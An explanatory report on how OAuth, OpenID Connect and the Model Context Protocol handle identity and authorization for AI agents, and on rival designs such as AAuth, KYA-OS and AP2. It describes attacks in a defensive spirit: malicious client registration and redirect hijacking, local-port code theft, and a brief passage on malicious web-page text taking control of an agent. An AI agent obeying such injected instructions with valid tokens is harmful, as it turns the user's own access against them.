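# The OpenID Foundation and the OAuth community on identity for AI agents

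## How OAuth and OpenID Connect work, and who maintains them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email, querying databases, or booking meetings. To do this, it often needs access to a person's or company's accounts on services run by someone else. Each service has to determine which software is making a request, on whose behalf, and with what permission. Websites and phone apps have handled the same problem for over a decade with two connected standards. OAuth lets a person give one application limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, lets an application identify the user. The engineers who maintain these standards want agents to use them too.

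### One request, step by step

Alice asks an AI assistant to read her work calendar and tell her what the week looks like. Another company hosts the calendar, so the assistant needs access to her account there. Alice could give it her password, but *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists problems with this approach. The assistant has to store the password, it can do anything in the account that Alice can, and she can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that limits what the assistant can do and for how long.

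In OAuth's terms, the assistant is the client, the software that asks for access. The resource server holds the calendar. The authorization server, which Parecki (2025) calls the "token factory" in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, obtains Alice's approval and issues the token. The calendar company may run the two servers together or separately. Alice is the resource owner, the party who can grant access. Her role is open to dispute if the calendar is for work, and Parecki thinks an employer's IT administrator should ideally give this kind of consent instead of the employee.

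The assistant starts by sending Alice's browser to the authorization server. The web address includes the assistant's client identifier, the permissions it is requesting, and a redirect address where the browser should return afterwards.

The authorization server then logs Alice in. The assistant has no access to this step, so the calendar company can add a second login factor without the assistant's developer changing anything. A consent screen then shows Alice which application is requesting access, and to what. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, point out that a malicious program could pose as a well-known assistant on this screen, leading Alice to approve the wrong software. The redirect address also affects security, because whoever controls it receives what the server sends next.

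If Alice approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorization code, which the assistant can exchange for a token that gives access to the calendar. The draft recommends that the code last ten minutes at most. The assistant makes the exchange by contacting the authorization server directly, which keeps the token out of Alice's browser, where it might leak. The assistant then uses the token to get the week's events from the calendar.

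One weak point remains: the code did pass through the browser, and a thief who copied it there could try to redeem it first. Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE, closes that gap. Before the flow begins, the assistant generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it secret. It sends along only a hash of the string, the code challenge:

code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code verifier))

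SHA-256 is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When the assistant redeems the code, it also sends the verifier. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier, so a thief who has only the code cannot redeem it. PKCE began as an optional extension to OAuth 2.0, and the 2.1 draft requires it with one narrow exception. It proves only that whoever redeems the code also began the flow, so a fraudulent assistant that begins its own flow will pass the check.

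### What the token permits

The permissions Alice approved are attached to the token as scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as read-only access to the calendar. OAuth defines how a client requests scopes but not the scope values themselves; each authorization server defines its own, unless an extension supplies some. The server may grant less than the client requested, but it must then tell the client what it granted.

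A scope specifies a kind of access but not its purpose. A token for reading Alice's calendar can be used to summarize her week or to copy every meeting she has ever had. This was less of a problem when the client was a conventional application whose programmers had fixed its behavior in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, stresses that an agent chooses its actions while it runs. An OAuth extension can describe permitted actions in more detail than a scope name allows, but someone still has to know in advance which details to specify.

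Access tokens also expire after a period set by the authorization server, which is one hour in the OAuth 2.1 draft's sample response. A client that needs longer access may receive a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower one. If Alice withdraws her approval, the server can revoke the refresh token, and the assistant has to start again from the consent screen.

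Short lifetimes limit how long a token can keep working after a policy changes. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates its policies when it creates a token, and that the resource server then needs only to validate the token. This saves the resource server work. But if Alice's employer tightens its rules at 9:10, a token issued at 9:00 may keep working until it expires, unless the resource server checks back with the authorization server, and an agent can make many calls in that time.

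The other limit is the audience, the service for which a token is valid. The authorization server names that service in the token, and every other resource server must refuse the token. This prevents one token from working at several services, each of which could replay it against the others. It does not prevent every misuse, because most access tokens are bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who holds one can use it. Suppose the assistant also connects to a travel site whose operator is dishonest. If the assistant sent the site Alice's calendar token, the operator could use it to read her calendar, since the token is meant for the calendar. To prevent such theft, the draft recommends tying the token to a secret that the legitimate client has to prove it knows.

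Agents sometimes work without a user like Alice, for example when running a nightly job over a company's own records. OAuth's client credentials grant covers this case. The client authenticates as itself and receives a token under an arrangement made beforehand, with no browser or consent screen.

### Who is this, and what may it do?

OAuth covers authorization, which establishes what somebody may do, but not authentication, which establishes who they are. The OAuth 2.1 draft states explicitly that OAuth is not an authentication protocol. At the end of the flow above, the assistant has a token that gives it access to a calendar, but OAuth has not told it whose calendar it is. The assistant is not supposed to look inside the token to find out, because the token's contents are for the resource server.

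Developers often worked around this by using the access token to fetch a user identifier from some service and treating that as a login. Hardt and colleagues warn that the practice lies outside the OAuth standard and its security analysis. OpenID Connect provides a standard way to log users in. *OpenID Connect 1.0 draft-01* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) added a standard scope named "openid". A client that includes this scope in its request gets a second credential alongside the access token, called an ID token, which carries information about the login.

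Alice's case is likely to involve both standards, with OpenID Connect running inside the OAuth flow. Her employer runs an identity provider, the single sign-on service staff use to reach all their work applications. When the assistant sends her to the calendar's authorization server, that server can use OpenID Connect to confirm with the identity provider that she is Alice, and only then request her permission for the assistant to read her calendar. Parecki recommends drawing "user logs in" and "user authorizes" as two boxes, since a company can replace the first without changing the second.

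OpenID Connect verifies the identity of the end user but not of the assistant. OAuth lets a client authenticate to the authorization server, for instance with a shared secret, but a program that runs on Alice's laptop cannot keep such a secret safe, and the OAuth 2.1 draft calls for client authentication only where it is possible. The standards therefore let a service identify Alice much more reliably than the software that acts for her.

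### The Model Context Protocol

An assistant that reads calendars will soon need to read files, submit expense claims and search a customer database. Without a common protocol, its developer has to write a separate connection to each system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the connection, and it is now the main setting in which AI agents use OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits.

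The application Alice uses is the host. It contains the language model or connects to one, enforces security policies, and creates a separate client for each server it uses. A server is a program that mainly offers tools, which are functions the model can choose to call, such as one that lists calendar events. It can also offer read-only data and ready-made prompts, and it may run on Alice's own machine or at a remote company. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture description, the full conversation stays with the host and servers receive only what they need, so the calendar server should not receive what Alice told the travel site.

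In the published specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a protected MCP server is the OAuth resource server and an MCP client is the OAuth client. The authorization server can be part of the same system as the MCP server or separate from it. Parecki uses PayPal's MCP server as an example. It has its own authorization server, which has no login page and sends the user straight to PayPal's ordinary authorization page. This extra step is not visible to the assistant. Parecki says the added layer keeps token audiences separate, because a client should not hold one token that works at both the MCP server and the company's regular API.

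The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes some of OAuth's recommendations mandatory. A client must name the MCP server it wants to reach both when it asks for approval and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it, and it must not pass such tokens along. However, authorization is optional in MCP, so a system that uses MCP does not necessarily use OAuth. The OAuth rules apply to servers reached over the web, while a server on the user's own machine should get its credentials from its local environment, for example from a stored key.

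### Who writes the rules

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, writes OAuth. The group published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012. OAuth 2.1 brings later security advice into one document and drops features that proved insecure, but it is still a draft. Draft 16 is dated September 3, 2026, and the group plans to send OAuth 2.1 to the IETF's steering group for approval in December 2026. MCP, which is very widely used, already requires OAuth 2.1, although its text can still change.

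The working group's formal work now also includes agents. Its charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), dated June 4, 2026, puts "complex delegation" on the work program. This covers new mechanisms or extensions for automated agents that act for users, including agents that cross from one organization's systems into another's. The charter commits the group to work on the topic but does not yet supply a standard.

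The OpenID Foundation writes OpenID Connect and related profiles, which specify how to use a general standard in a particular setting. Its working groups do the protocol work. One of them, AuthZEN, works on how applications request authorization decisions from a separate service. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that AuthZEN had adopted two drafts relevant to agents. One covers what happens when an action still needs somebody's approval, and the other covers authorization for individual MCP tools.

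The OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* sets out the charter for the group of that name. The group is to collect use cases, find the ones that existing standards do not cover, and agree on terminology. The gaps already listed in the charter include how an agent asserts its identity to an outside server and what a token should contain when it moves between two agents. The group may not develop protocols. That work has to go to a working group at the Foundation or a partner body, so the community group cannot turn its opinions about what agents need into standards on its own.

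MCP came from outside these circles. Anthropic built it for internal use and released it as open source in November 2024. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic announced that it was donating MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI founded the new foundation. According to Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, a top-tier membership costs $350,000; the eight companies at that level also include Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft.

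When Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, the same maintainers stayed in charge under the same process. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction.

These bodies are formally separate, but many of the same people work in them. Aaron Parecki is Director of Identity Standards at Okta, a company that sells identity providers. He also lists himself as an editor in the OAuth working group and a member of the OpenID Foundation's board (Parecki, 2026), and he co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft with two others. In April 2025 he proposed changes to MCP's authorization rules that were in the specification by June. Okta is a paying member of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). According to the byline of *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale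 and Olivier, 2026), Atul Tulshibagwale of the security company CrowdStrike co-chairs both the community group that may not write protocols and AuthZEN, which may. The overlap helps explain how a fix can get from a blog post into MCP in under three months. It also means that support for extending OAuth from several of these organizations is not several independent judgments, and that some of the supporters work for companies that sell what the standards describe.

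## The positions on extending OAuth or designing something new

Engineers who work on agent identity mostly agree that an agent should have its own credentials instead of borrowing its user's password, but they disagree about where those credentials should come from. The OpenID Foundation wants to extend the standards that services already use. Some companies are building their own products and protocols now and leaving standardization for later. Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0, has drafted a new protocol to run alongside it, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation is developing a framework around identifiers that work without a central login system.

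### Extending the existing standards

The case for extending OAuth starts from the claim that an agent calling an outside service acts as an OAuth client like any other, whether a language model or a fixed script composed the request. South argues this in the OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025. If this is right, the lessons of securing web and mobile applications also apply to agents. The Foundation has worked on identity standards for nearly two decades, according to its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

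Many companies also already use a protocol called SCIM to create and remove employee accounts across their applications as people join and leave. A draft extension to SCIM adds agents as a type of account. A company that suspects someone has taken over an agent could then delete that agent's identity from every application at once. Revoking only the agent's current token would leave its registration in place, where it could be used later.

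South mainly warns that the alternative could lead to fragmentation. If every vendor invents its own agent identity, developers have to write a separate integration for each, and each system has its own security model and weaknesses. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) provides some evidence that this has begun. Its survey of the products on sale found that they rely on incompatible credential formats, roots of trust and delegation rules.

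South also concedes a good deal. OAuth 2.1 works well inside one trust domain, meaning a set of systems that rely on one authority to identify users and software, and while the user is present. An employee's assistant that looks things up in the company's customer database fits that description. Three of the white paper's examples do not:

- A financial adviser's agent gathers a client's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three, so the agent has to prove to the investment platform that authority originating at the bank is genuine.
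- An agent sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several weeks. Short-lived tokens tied to a manager's login session do not suit this work. A durable identity for the agent would, but it is also a more valuable thing to steal.
- A chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. It can read salary data because the officer can, and it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel. South knows of no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions.

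For unattended work, South recommends an existing OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends its request to the authorization server, which prompts the user on a separate device, such as a phone. The agent can do other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that human approval cannot keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents act. South largely agrees, because an agent told to improve an advertising campaign might make hundreds of changes in seconds, and people who face that many prompts start approving them without reading. South therefore suggests approving a policy beforehand, such as a spending limit, but acknowledges that permission broad enough to cover whatever a flexible agent may need is usually broader than the task requires.

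The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports extending OAuth. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for comments to help plan a demonstration project, and it drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August post based partly on those comments, recommends building on OAuth 2.0 and other established standards. NIST sells no identity products, so its view is a more useful check on the OpenID Foundation's, though NIST consulted the same industry.

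Much of Fisher's advice concerns habits that OAuth was meant to end. Users should stop giving agents their passwords. Each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for one service. Fisher also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension in which the client signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token doesn't work without the key. Many companies lack these basics, and their practical alternative to OAuth is a shared key rather than a better protocol. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that work for anyone who holds them.

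For identifying the agent itself, Fisher points to SPIFFE, a standard that gives a running program a short-lived cryptographic identity. The company's infrastructure first checks facts about the program, such as which software image it runs from. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block has combined SPIFFE with OAuth in production. But SPIFFE requires control of the machines where the agent runs, which an outside service doesn't have. *AI-Auth* (2026), an individual submission to the IETF rather than an agreed standard, describes how to combine these parts into one system for agents. Its section on security considerations was still a placeholder in the early version that Otsuka and colleagues examined.

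Fisher is less confident about consumers. A shop cannot control the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with the agent, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart. OAuth alone does not make the secure method easy, and Fisher concludes that people will keep sharing passwords unless it is.

### Building first and standardizing later

Companies that build their own systems can argue that standards take longer to arrive than products. Microsoft and other vendors were already rolling out identity products for agents in October 2025, while the OAuth working group's June 2026 charter only commits it to start on the harder delegation problems. Fisher calls it understandable that companies put features first, since they need to show a return on their AI spending and a mature security framework takes time. Another argument is that designers learn what a standard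 must cover by watching people use a product. MCP had no authentication in its initial design, and its maintainers adopted OAuth after community feedback.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is one of these products. South describes it as part of a wider move by identity vendors to treat agents as entities in their own right, so that administrators can find, approve and audit them much as they do employees. This approach is close to what NIST recommends, and companies can use it before the standards bodies agree on a common format. But South found limited interoperability between these products, so an agent registered in one vendor's system can have difficulty dealing with a service that uses another's.

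Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the narrower problem of how a merchant can know that a customer wanted what an agent is buying. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of the customer's instructions. For example, if Alice asks her assistant to buy a train ticket to Boston for under $100, a mandate would record the destination and the price limit.

1. Her instruction becomes a signed Intent Mandate, which records what she asked for and the conditions she set.
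2. The assistant finds a ticket for $84 that meets them.
3. Alice approves that particular ticket, and her approval signs a Cart Mandate for the purchase. If she authorized the purchase in advance, the assistant can generate the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the ticket meets her conditions exactly.

Together, the two records link the purchase to Alice's request, whereas an OAuth scope would show only that the assistant had permission to buy things. The evidence is weaker when Alice authorizes the purchase in advance, because the agent then produces the second record itself. A price limit is easy to check afterwards, but a condition such as "a convenient time" is not. AP2 extends MCP and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. It does not replace OAuth, because the underlying payment systems still need to control access to their accounts.

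A company can build a protocol first and make it an open standard later. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation about a year after releasing it, and the identity company Vouched has since done the same with an agent identity framework. But this order can make the design work harder. MCP's maintainers, for example, had to fit authorization to a protocol that people were already using.

### AAuth: a new protocol beside OAuth

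Hardt's objection to OAuth is that a client has no identity of its own. Each authorization server issues its own client identifiers, so the one an application uses at Google means nothing at GitHub. This was tolerable when a developer could visit each company's website and register by hand. Agents find services while they are working. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, therefore starts from an identity that any service can check. (A 2025 draft by Rosenberg and White (2025), in *AAuth*, uses the same name for something quite different, an extension to OAuth 2.1.)

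In version 11 of Hardt's draft, dated September 25, 2026, each running copy of an agent generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and proves its identity to an agent provider, a server that manages a group of agents. The provider issues an agent token that ties the public key to an identifier. The agent signs every request, and the signature covers the method, the host and the path, so an attacker cannot redirect a captured request to another service. The service receiving the request looks up the provider's published keys and checks the token and signature. The agent does not have to register with the service in advance, because its first API call serves as the registration.

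AAuth removes the need for an agent to register with each service, though the agent still has to enroll with a provider. Hardt calls the identity "self-sovereign" but does not let agents certify themselves, reasoning that a separate provider can manage thousands of them and refuse or revoke tokens.

A service can choose among five access modes, and can use different ones for different operations:

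| Access mode | What the service learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person it acts for | The service's own login or consent process |
| Person identity | Which person it acts for | The person's chosen server |
| Person-server authorization | The person and the access they agreed to | The person's chosen server |
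| Federated authorization | The person and a policy decision | The service's access server |

Agent identity is meant to replace API keys. The service recognizes the agent's signature and applies its own rules. If it needs to connect the agent to Alice's account, it can send her to a login page once. In resource-managed access, the service keeps its existing OAuth consent screen and tokens, but wraps the token so that it works only with the agent's signature. Hardt says AAuth "complements OAuth", mainly in the sense that a company can put AAuth in front of an existing system.

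The other three modes add a person server, which Alice chooses to represent her to every service. In the person identity mode, this server gives her assistant a token that identifies her to one particular service as the person the assistant acts for. This is a login and grants no permissions, although a service may require nothing more than the person's identity.

Person-server authorization adds user consent. If the assistant requests access to Alice's calendar, the calendar service replies with a signed statement of the access required. The assistant takes this to Alice's person server, which obtains her approval and issues a token that lasts at most an hour. The signature prevents anyone from substituting another service partway through. In federated authorization, Alice's person server negotiates directly with the calendar service's own access server, which applies the service's policies.

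A person server can also supervise what Hardt calls a mission, a plain-language description of a task that Alice approves. The server keeps a log and judges each new request against it. Hardt's example is whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Hardt argues that a fixed list of permissions cannot settle such questions, and that earlier attempts to define machine-readable permissions across organizations failed because the organizations could not agree on what the permissions meant. Alice or another system acting for her, possibly an AI, then makes the decision.

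AAuth is an early individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Hardt lists four implementations, describes all of them as exploratory, and names the same contact for two. The design is still changing, and version 11 introduced the token for person identity and removed a field that recorded delegation. A protocol designed to fix OAuth's weaknesses also does not automatically win adoption. The IETF had already published GNAP, a protocol with similar aims, in October 2024. Like AAuth, it lets clients identify themselves without registering first, but MCP's designers chose OAuth. Hardt thinks GNAP leaves too many choices to implementers and does not allow for a service that signs its own requests for authorization.

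### Which of OAuth's assumptions are the problem?

Hardt gives six reasons for not extending OAuth. The least persuasive is that bearer tokens can be stolen, because DPoP already ties OAuth tokens to a key, and Hardt recommends it for existing OAuth systems. AAuth's remaining advantage is that an agent can prove who it is before any service has issued it a token.

Hardt also objects that OAuth clients have no independent identity and must register in advance. These objections fit OAuth as published in 2012 fairly well, but extensions have since eased both limits. One proposal lets a client use a web address as an identifier that any server can look up. That address identifies an application, however, so every copy of the assistant shares it. AAuth identifies each copy, so an administrator could shut down a compromised one and leave the rest running.

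Hardt also says that OAuth has no layer for missions, permissions and audit records. He accepts that engineers could build one as a set of extensions, but thinks the result would be less coherent. If he is right, that is a reason to prefer a new design, but it does not prove that OAuth cannot support agents.

The deepest objections concern whom the servers represent. An OAuth resource server checks tokens but does not sign a statement of what it is requesting, and the authorization server belongs to the side that holds the data. Alice has no server of her own to deal with all these services. A draft OAuth extension partly solves this for employees by letting a corporate identity provider vouch for them to outside applications, but a private individual usually has no such provider.

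Otsuka and colleagues criticize OAuth on different grounds, saying it assumes that a person is present to give consent and that delegation takes a single step, from one client to one service. The claim about consent is too broad, because OAuth's client credentials grant needs no user at all and refresh tokens let a client continue after the user leaves. The claim does hold in the common case where an agent, hours into a task, needs a permission that nobody has approved. The single-step assumption is the more serious problem, because agents hand work to other agents. In their assessment of the standards, Otsuka and colleagues rate OAuth 2.0 "Partial" and SAML, an older login standard, "Fails". The "Partial" rating is milder than their statement elsewhere that OAuth is structurally unable to govern agents that create other agents.

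They also argue that identity for AI agents needs a design from first principles, because agents have no body, stable behavior or legal standing, and anyone can copy them. This argument is stronger against systems that identify humans than against OAuth, whose clients have always been software that people can copy. Their concern about behavior applies more widely. Malicious text on a web page can take control of an agent without touching its credentials, and the agent will then carry out an attacker's instructions with a valid token. Changing the identity protocol does not solve this problem, since the agent would also sign those requests correctly under AAuth.

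### Decentralized identifiers

Supporters of decentralized identifiers (DIDs) think the dependence on one company's login system should change. The holder of a DID controls it with cryptographic keys. Other parties can issue the holder verifiable credentials, which are signed statements such as "this agent may spend up to $200 for Alice." A service that receives a credential can check the signature itself, without an arrangement with Alice's identity provider.

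Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS) applies this to agents. Vouched donated the framework in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), and a task force of several organizations is now refining it. DIF's executive director, Grace Rachmany, argues that centralized identity systems "break down" when agents work across organizations. South concedes that OAuth has much the same gap. The announcement describes early demonstrations in which agents made purchases while the merchant verified which agent was acting, who the buyer was and whether the buyer had given permission. It comes from the framework's sponsors and includes no measurements of how well this worked.

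KYA-OS departs less from existing standards than its premise suggests. The lowest of its three conformance levels uses identifiers from OpenID Connect. The second adds full DIDs, delegation credentials and revocation, and the third adds lifecycle management and permanent audit records. Writing for the OpenID Foundation, South also lists DIDs among the models worth considering for agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that the approach is as decentralized as its name suggests, because somebody still has to run the registries, maintain the revocation lists and decide which issuers to trust. Organizations that cannot take part in those arrangements may find their agents shut out.

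### Where the positions part

One disagreement is about first contact, when an agent and a service have no earlier relationship. South sees a trust problem on both sides because the service does not know the agent and the user has no reason to trust the service. He wants the agent to stop and ask the user before it shares any data. Hardt wants the service to be able to verify the agent immediately, and KYA-OS is designed to allow this. But a valid signature from an unknown provider shows only that the caller controls a certain key, and an attacker can set up a provider too. If services are satisfied with recognizing the same caller each time and limiting what it can do, advance registration is mostly a burden, and the newer designs have an advantage. If they insist that someone they already trust vouch for the agent, any protocol will need registries or agreements between companies, and the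 case for keeping OAuth is stronger.

The other disagreement is about proof of authority. South wants a token to name both the user who gave permission and the agent that used it, so that a service can record both. KYA-OS puts the permission in a credential that the agent carries, and AP2 puts it in signed mandates. Hardt withholds the agent's identifier from the service in all three modes that use a person server, so that services can't favor particular companies' agents and Alice can change assistants without losing her history at a service. The record of which agent did what stays with her person server. A merchant investigating a disputed order would have to get the agent's identity from that server, unless the merchant runs its own access server, which receives the agent's token.

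## Whether OAuth can connect agents and services that have never met

MCP assistants routinely connect to services they have never dealt with before. Alice, for example, pastes the web address of an MCP server into her assistant and expects the two to work together, even if the assistant's developer has never heard of the service. The developer therefore can't register the assistant in advance, as OAuth has traditionally required. Starting from one address, the assistant has to find the right authorization server, obtain a client identifier and get a token. MCP began without authorization rules, and its maintainers have revised the protocol four times since. The disputes behind those revisions are good evidence of how far OAuth can be adapted.

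### Finding the authorization server

The first authorization rules, dated March 26, 2025, in effect made each protected MCP server its own authorization server. Parecki traces this to a goal he supports, that a client should be able to work out everything it needs from the server's address. Under the rules, the client therefore looked at that address for a file listing where to request approval and tokens. A company whose authorization server was elsewhere had no way to point the client to it, and developers complained about having to build OAuth infrastructure for every tool they offered.

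In April 2025 Parecki proposed using a different file, called Protected Resource Metadata, in which a resource server names the authorization servers that issue tokens for it. Work on this format began in 2016, but the OAuth working group adopted it only in 2023, after Parecki argued that clients needed it. It became RFC 9728 on April 23, 2025. Discovery now works like this:

1. The assistant calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its error message can include the address of its metadata file.
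2. The assistant reads the file and picks an authorization server from the list.
3. It fetches that authorization server's own metadata, which lists the addresses for approval and tokens, and begins the usual OAuth flow.

MCP adopted this on June 18, 2025. The same revision added the RFC 8707 rule that a client must name the server it wants a token for. This protection matters more when the client and server have no prior relationship, because a client that connects to any address its user pastes in will eventually connect to a malicious server. If an authorization server does not support RFC 8707, the MCP rules leave the MCP server to confirm some other way that a token was meant for it.

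The dispute over discovery was easy to settle because OAuth's engineers had already designed the missing part. But a metadata file only lists where the assistant should go next, and anyone, including an attacker, can publish one.

### Registering with a stranger

Before an authorization server can ask for Alice's consent, it needs the client's name to show her and a redirect address for the authorization code. Supplying these by hand does not scale. Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, says MCP's registry lists 2,000 servers, so a hundred client applications could need 200,000 registrations. He compares the problem to email, where Mozilla cannot register its Thunderbird program with every mail server.

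MCP's first solution was Dynamic Client Registration. The client sends its name and redirect addresses to an open endpoint at the authorization server and immediately gets a client identifier back. Kenton Varda, an engineer at Cloudflare, argued in a comment that Willison (2025) republished that this "may actually be the most important unlock in the whole spec," because agents don't know in advance which servers they will connect to. He points out that almost nobody had implemented the extension before MCP required it. He also likes that MCP standardizes the login, because the software around the model can then handle it and keep the token away from the model. An agent that read a service's documentation and wrote its own login code would hold the token.

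Open registration turned out to be hard to run. The server receives only the information the caller chooses to provide, and the registration isn't tied to a developer account. South warns that this leaves no paper trail and that an attacker can overwhelm the endpoint with mass registrations.

Registration records also pile up. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of Claude Desktop, which registers separately on a user's Windows machine and Mac, so an administrator may find thousands of entries for one application. Deleting old entries can leave users stuck, because the server has no safe way to notify a client that its identifier no longer works. According to Parecki, some clients simply register again at every login, which makes the database grow faster.

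*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 MCP servers that offered open registration and found that 114 let an anonymous caller register any redirect address. An attacker can therefore register a client under a familiar name with their own redirect address, then send Alice a link to the real calendar's consent page. If she approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the flow.

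Of the 2,428 OAuth servers the researchers found, 1,118 advertised open registration. The researchers selected servers with this feature, so their result is not a failure rate for OAuth in general. Careless implementation also causes some of the danger. 81 of the 119 servers accepted requests that left out PKCE or used its weak form, although MCP requires clients to use PKCE.

Varda and the critics disagree less than they seem to. He values a client's ability to identify itself to a service without a person filling in a form. The critics mostly object to the method, in which the client creates a new record in the database of a service it has no prior relationship with.

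### A web address as an identifier

Client ID Metadata Documents keep the automatic introduction but remove the registration. The developer publishes a small file on a domain they control, and the file's address serves as the client identifier at every authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out the flow, which for Alice's assistant would go as follows:

1. The developer publishes a file containing the file's own address, the assistant's name and the redirect addresses it uses.
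2. The assistant sends Alice's browser to the calendar's authorization server and gives the file's address as its client identifier.
3. The authorization server logs Alice in, recognizes that the identifier is a web address and fetches the file.
4. It checks that the address written in the file exactly matches the one it fetched, and that the redirect address in the request is on the file's list. It may also check whether its own policy allows the domain.
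5. It shows Alice a consent page with the assistant's name and the host name of the redirect address. If she approves, the flow continues as usual.

An attacker can copy the assistant's name into a file on another domain, but can't add a redirect address to the file on the developer's domain. The authorization server doesn't have to keep a permanent record of the client, and an administrator can block an application by blocking one address. A client that runs on a web server can also publish a public key in its file and prove it holds the matching private key.

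Trusting a client now depends on trusting its domain. That works well if the authorization server's operator knows the domain, but otherwise the operator can tell only that somebody controls it. MCP lets each operator choose a policy, such as accepting every domain, checking a domain's age and reputation, or keeping a list of approved domains. A list is the most cautious of these, but it brings back the advance approval that MCP's designers were trying to avoid.

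Programs on the user's own machine are harder to identify. They often receive the authorization code at a local address, where other programs on the machine can listen too. A malicious program can present the address of the real assistant's file as its own identifier. The authorization server then fetches the real file, so Alice sees the real assistant's name. If she approves, the malicious program collects the code by listening on a local port.

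Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to display the redirect host name and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only local addresses. Legitimate software would often trigger this warning too, and MCP's own sample file lists only local addresses. The attacker must still persuade Alice to run a program, which is harder than getting her to click a link.

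The maintainers have suggested a stronger defense in which the developer's servers log the user in and sign a short-lived statement vouching for the client. They would eventually like operating systems to attest that a program is genuine. The current rules allow these checks but do not require them.

Fetching the file also creates a risk for the authorization server, because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could supply the address of an administration page inside the company's network, which the server can reach but the attacker cannot. The maintainers advise blocking internal addresses and limiting the time and size of each fetch. Parecki and Smith (2026), who wrote the draft standard, also acknowledge that the method works less well for clients without a stable public address, such as one still being developed on a programmer's laptop.

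On November 25, 2025, a month after the OAuth working group adopted the draft on metadata documents, MCP began recommending them and made Dynamic Client Registration optional. It deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in the revision of July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so Dynamic Client Registration will stay in the specification until at least July 2027. Metadata documents, its replacement, were still an IETF draft in July 2026.

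### When the employer decides

In *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*, Christian Posta objected that the June 2025 rules suited public services, where anyone can connect using any assistant, but not companies' internal systems. Companies do not let anonymous clients register. They also do not ask employees to grant access to company data, because the company already knows who each employee is and decides what she can reach. Posta added that established identity providers did not consistently support the OAuth extensions MCP relied on.

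He wanted MCP servers to receive the user's identity from the company's single sign-on system, and each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. A company could then let its tax agent, but not its reservations agent, call the tax calculator, no matter which employee was using them.

Parecki had already made part of this complaint. In *Enterprise-Ready MCP* (2025), he noted that an employee with ten MCP servers would have to log in and give consent ten times, and that her employer would not see the connections she made. If she connected ChatGPT to Asana, a project management service, the identity provider would record her login to Asana but not ChatGPT's access to it.

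His solution puts the identity provider between the two applications. Okta calls the design Cross App Access, and MCP includes it as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. At work, Alice's assistant would use it to reach her calendar in four steps:

1. Alice logs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, which gives the assistant an ID token.
2. The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests access to the calendar for Alice. This uses token exchange, an OAuth extension for trading one token for another.
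3. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this assistant, that Alice's account is active and includes the calendar, and that the administrator allows the connection. It then issues a signed assertion called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
4. The assistant presents the assertion to the calendar's authorization server. That server already trusts the identity provider's signing key, because employees log in to the calendar through the same provider, so it can verify the assertion and issue an access token.

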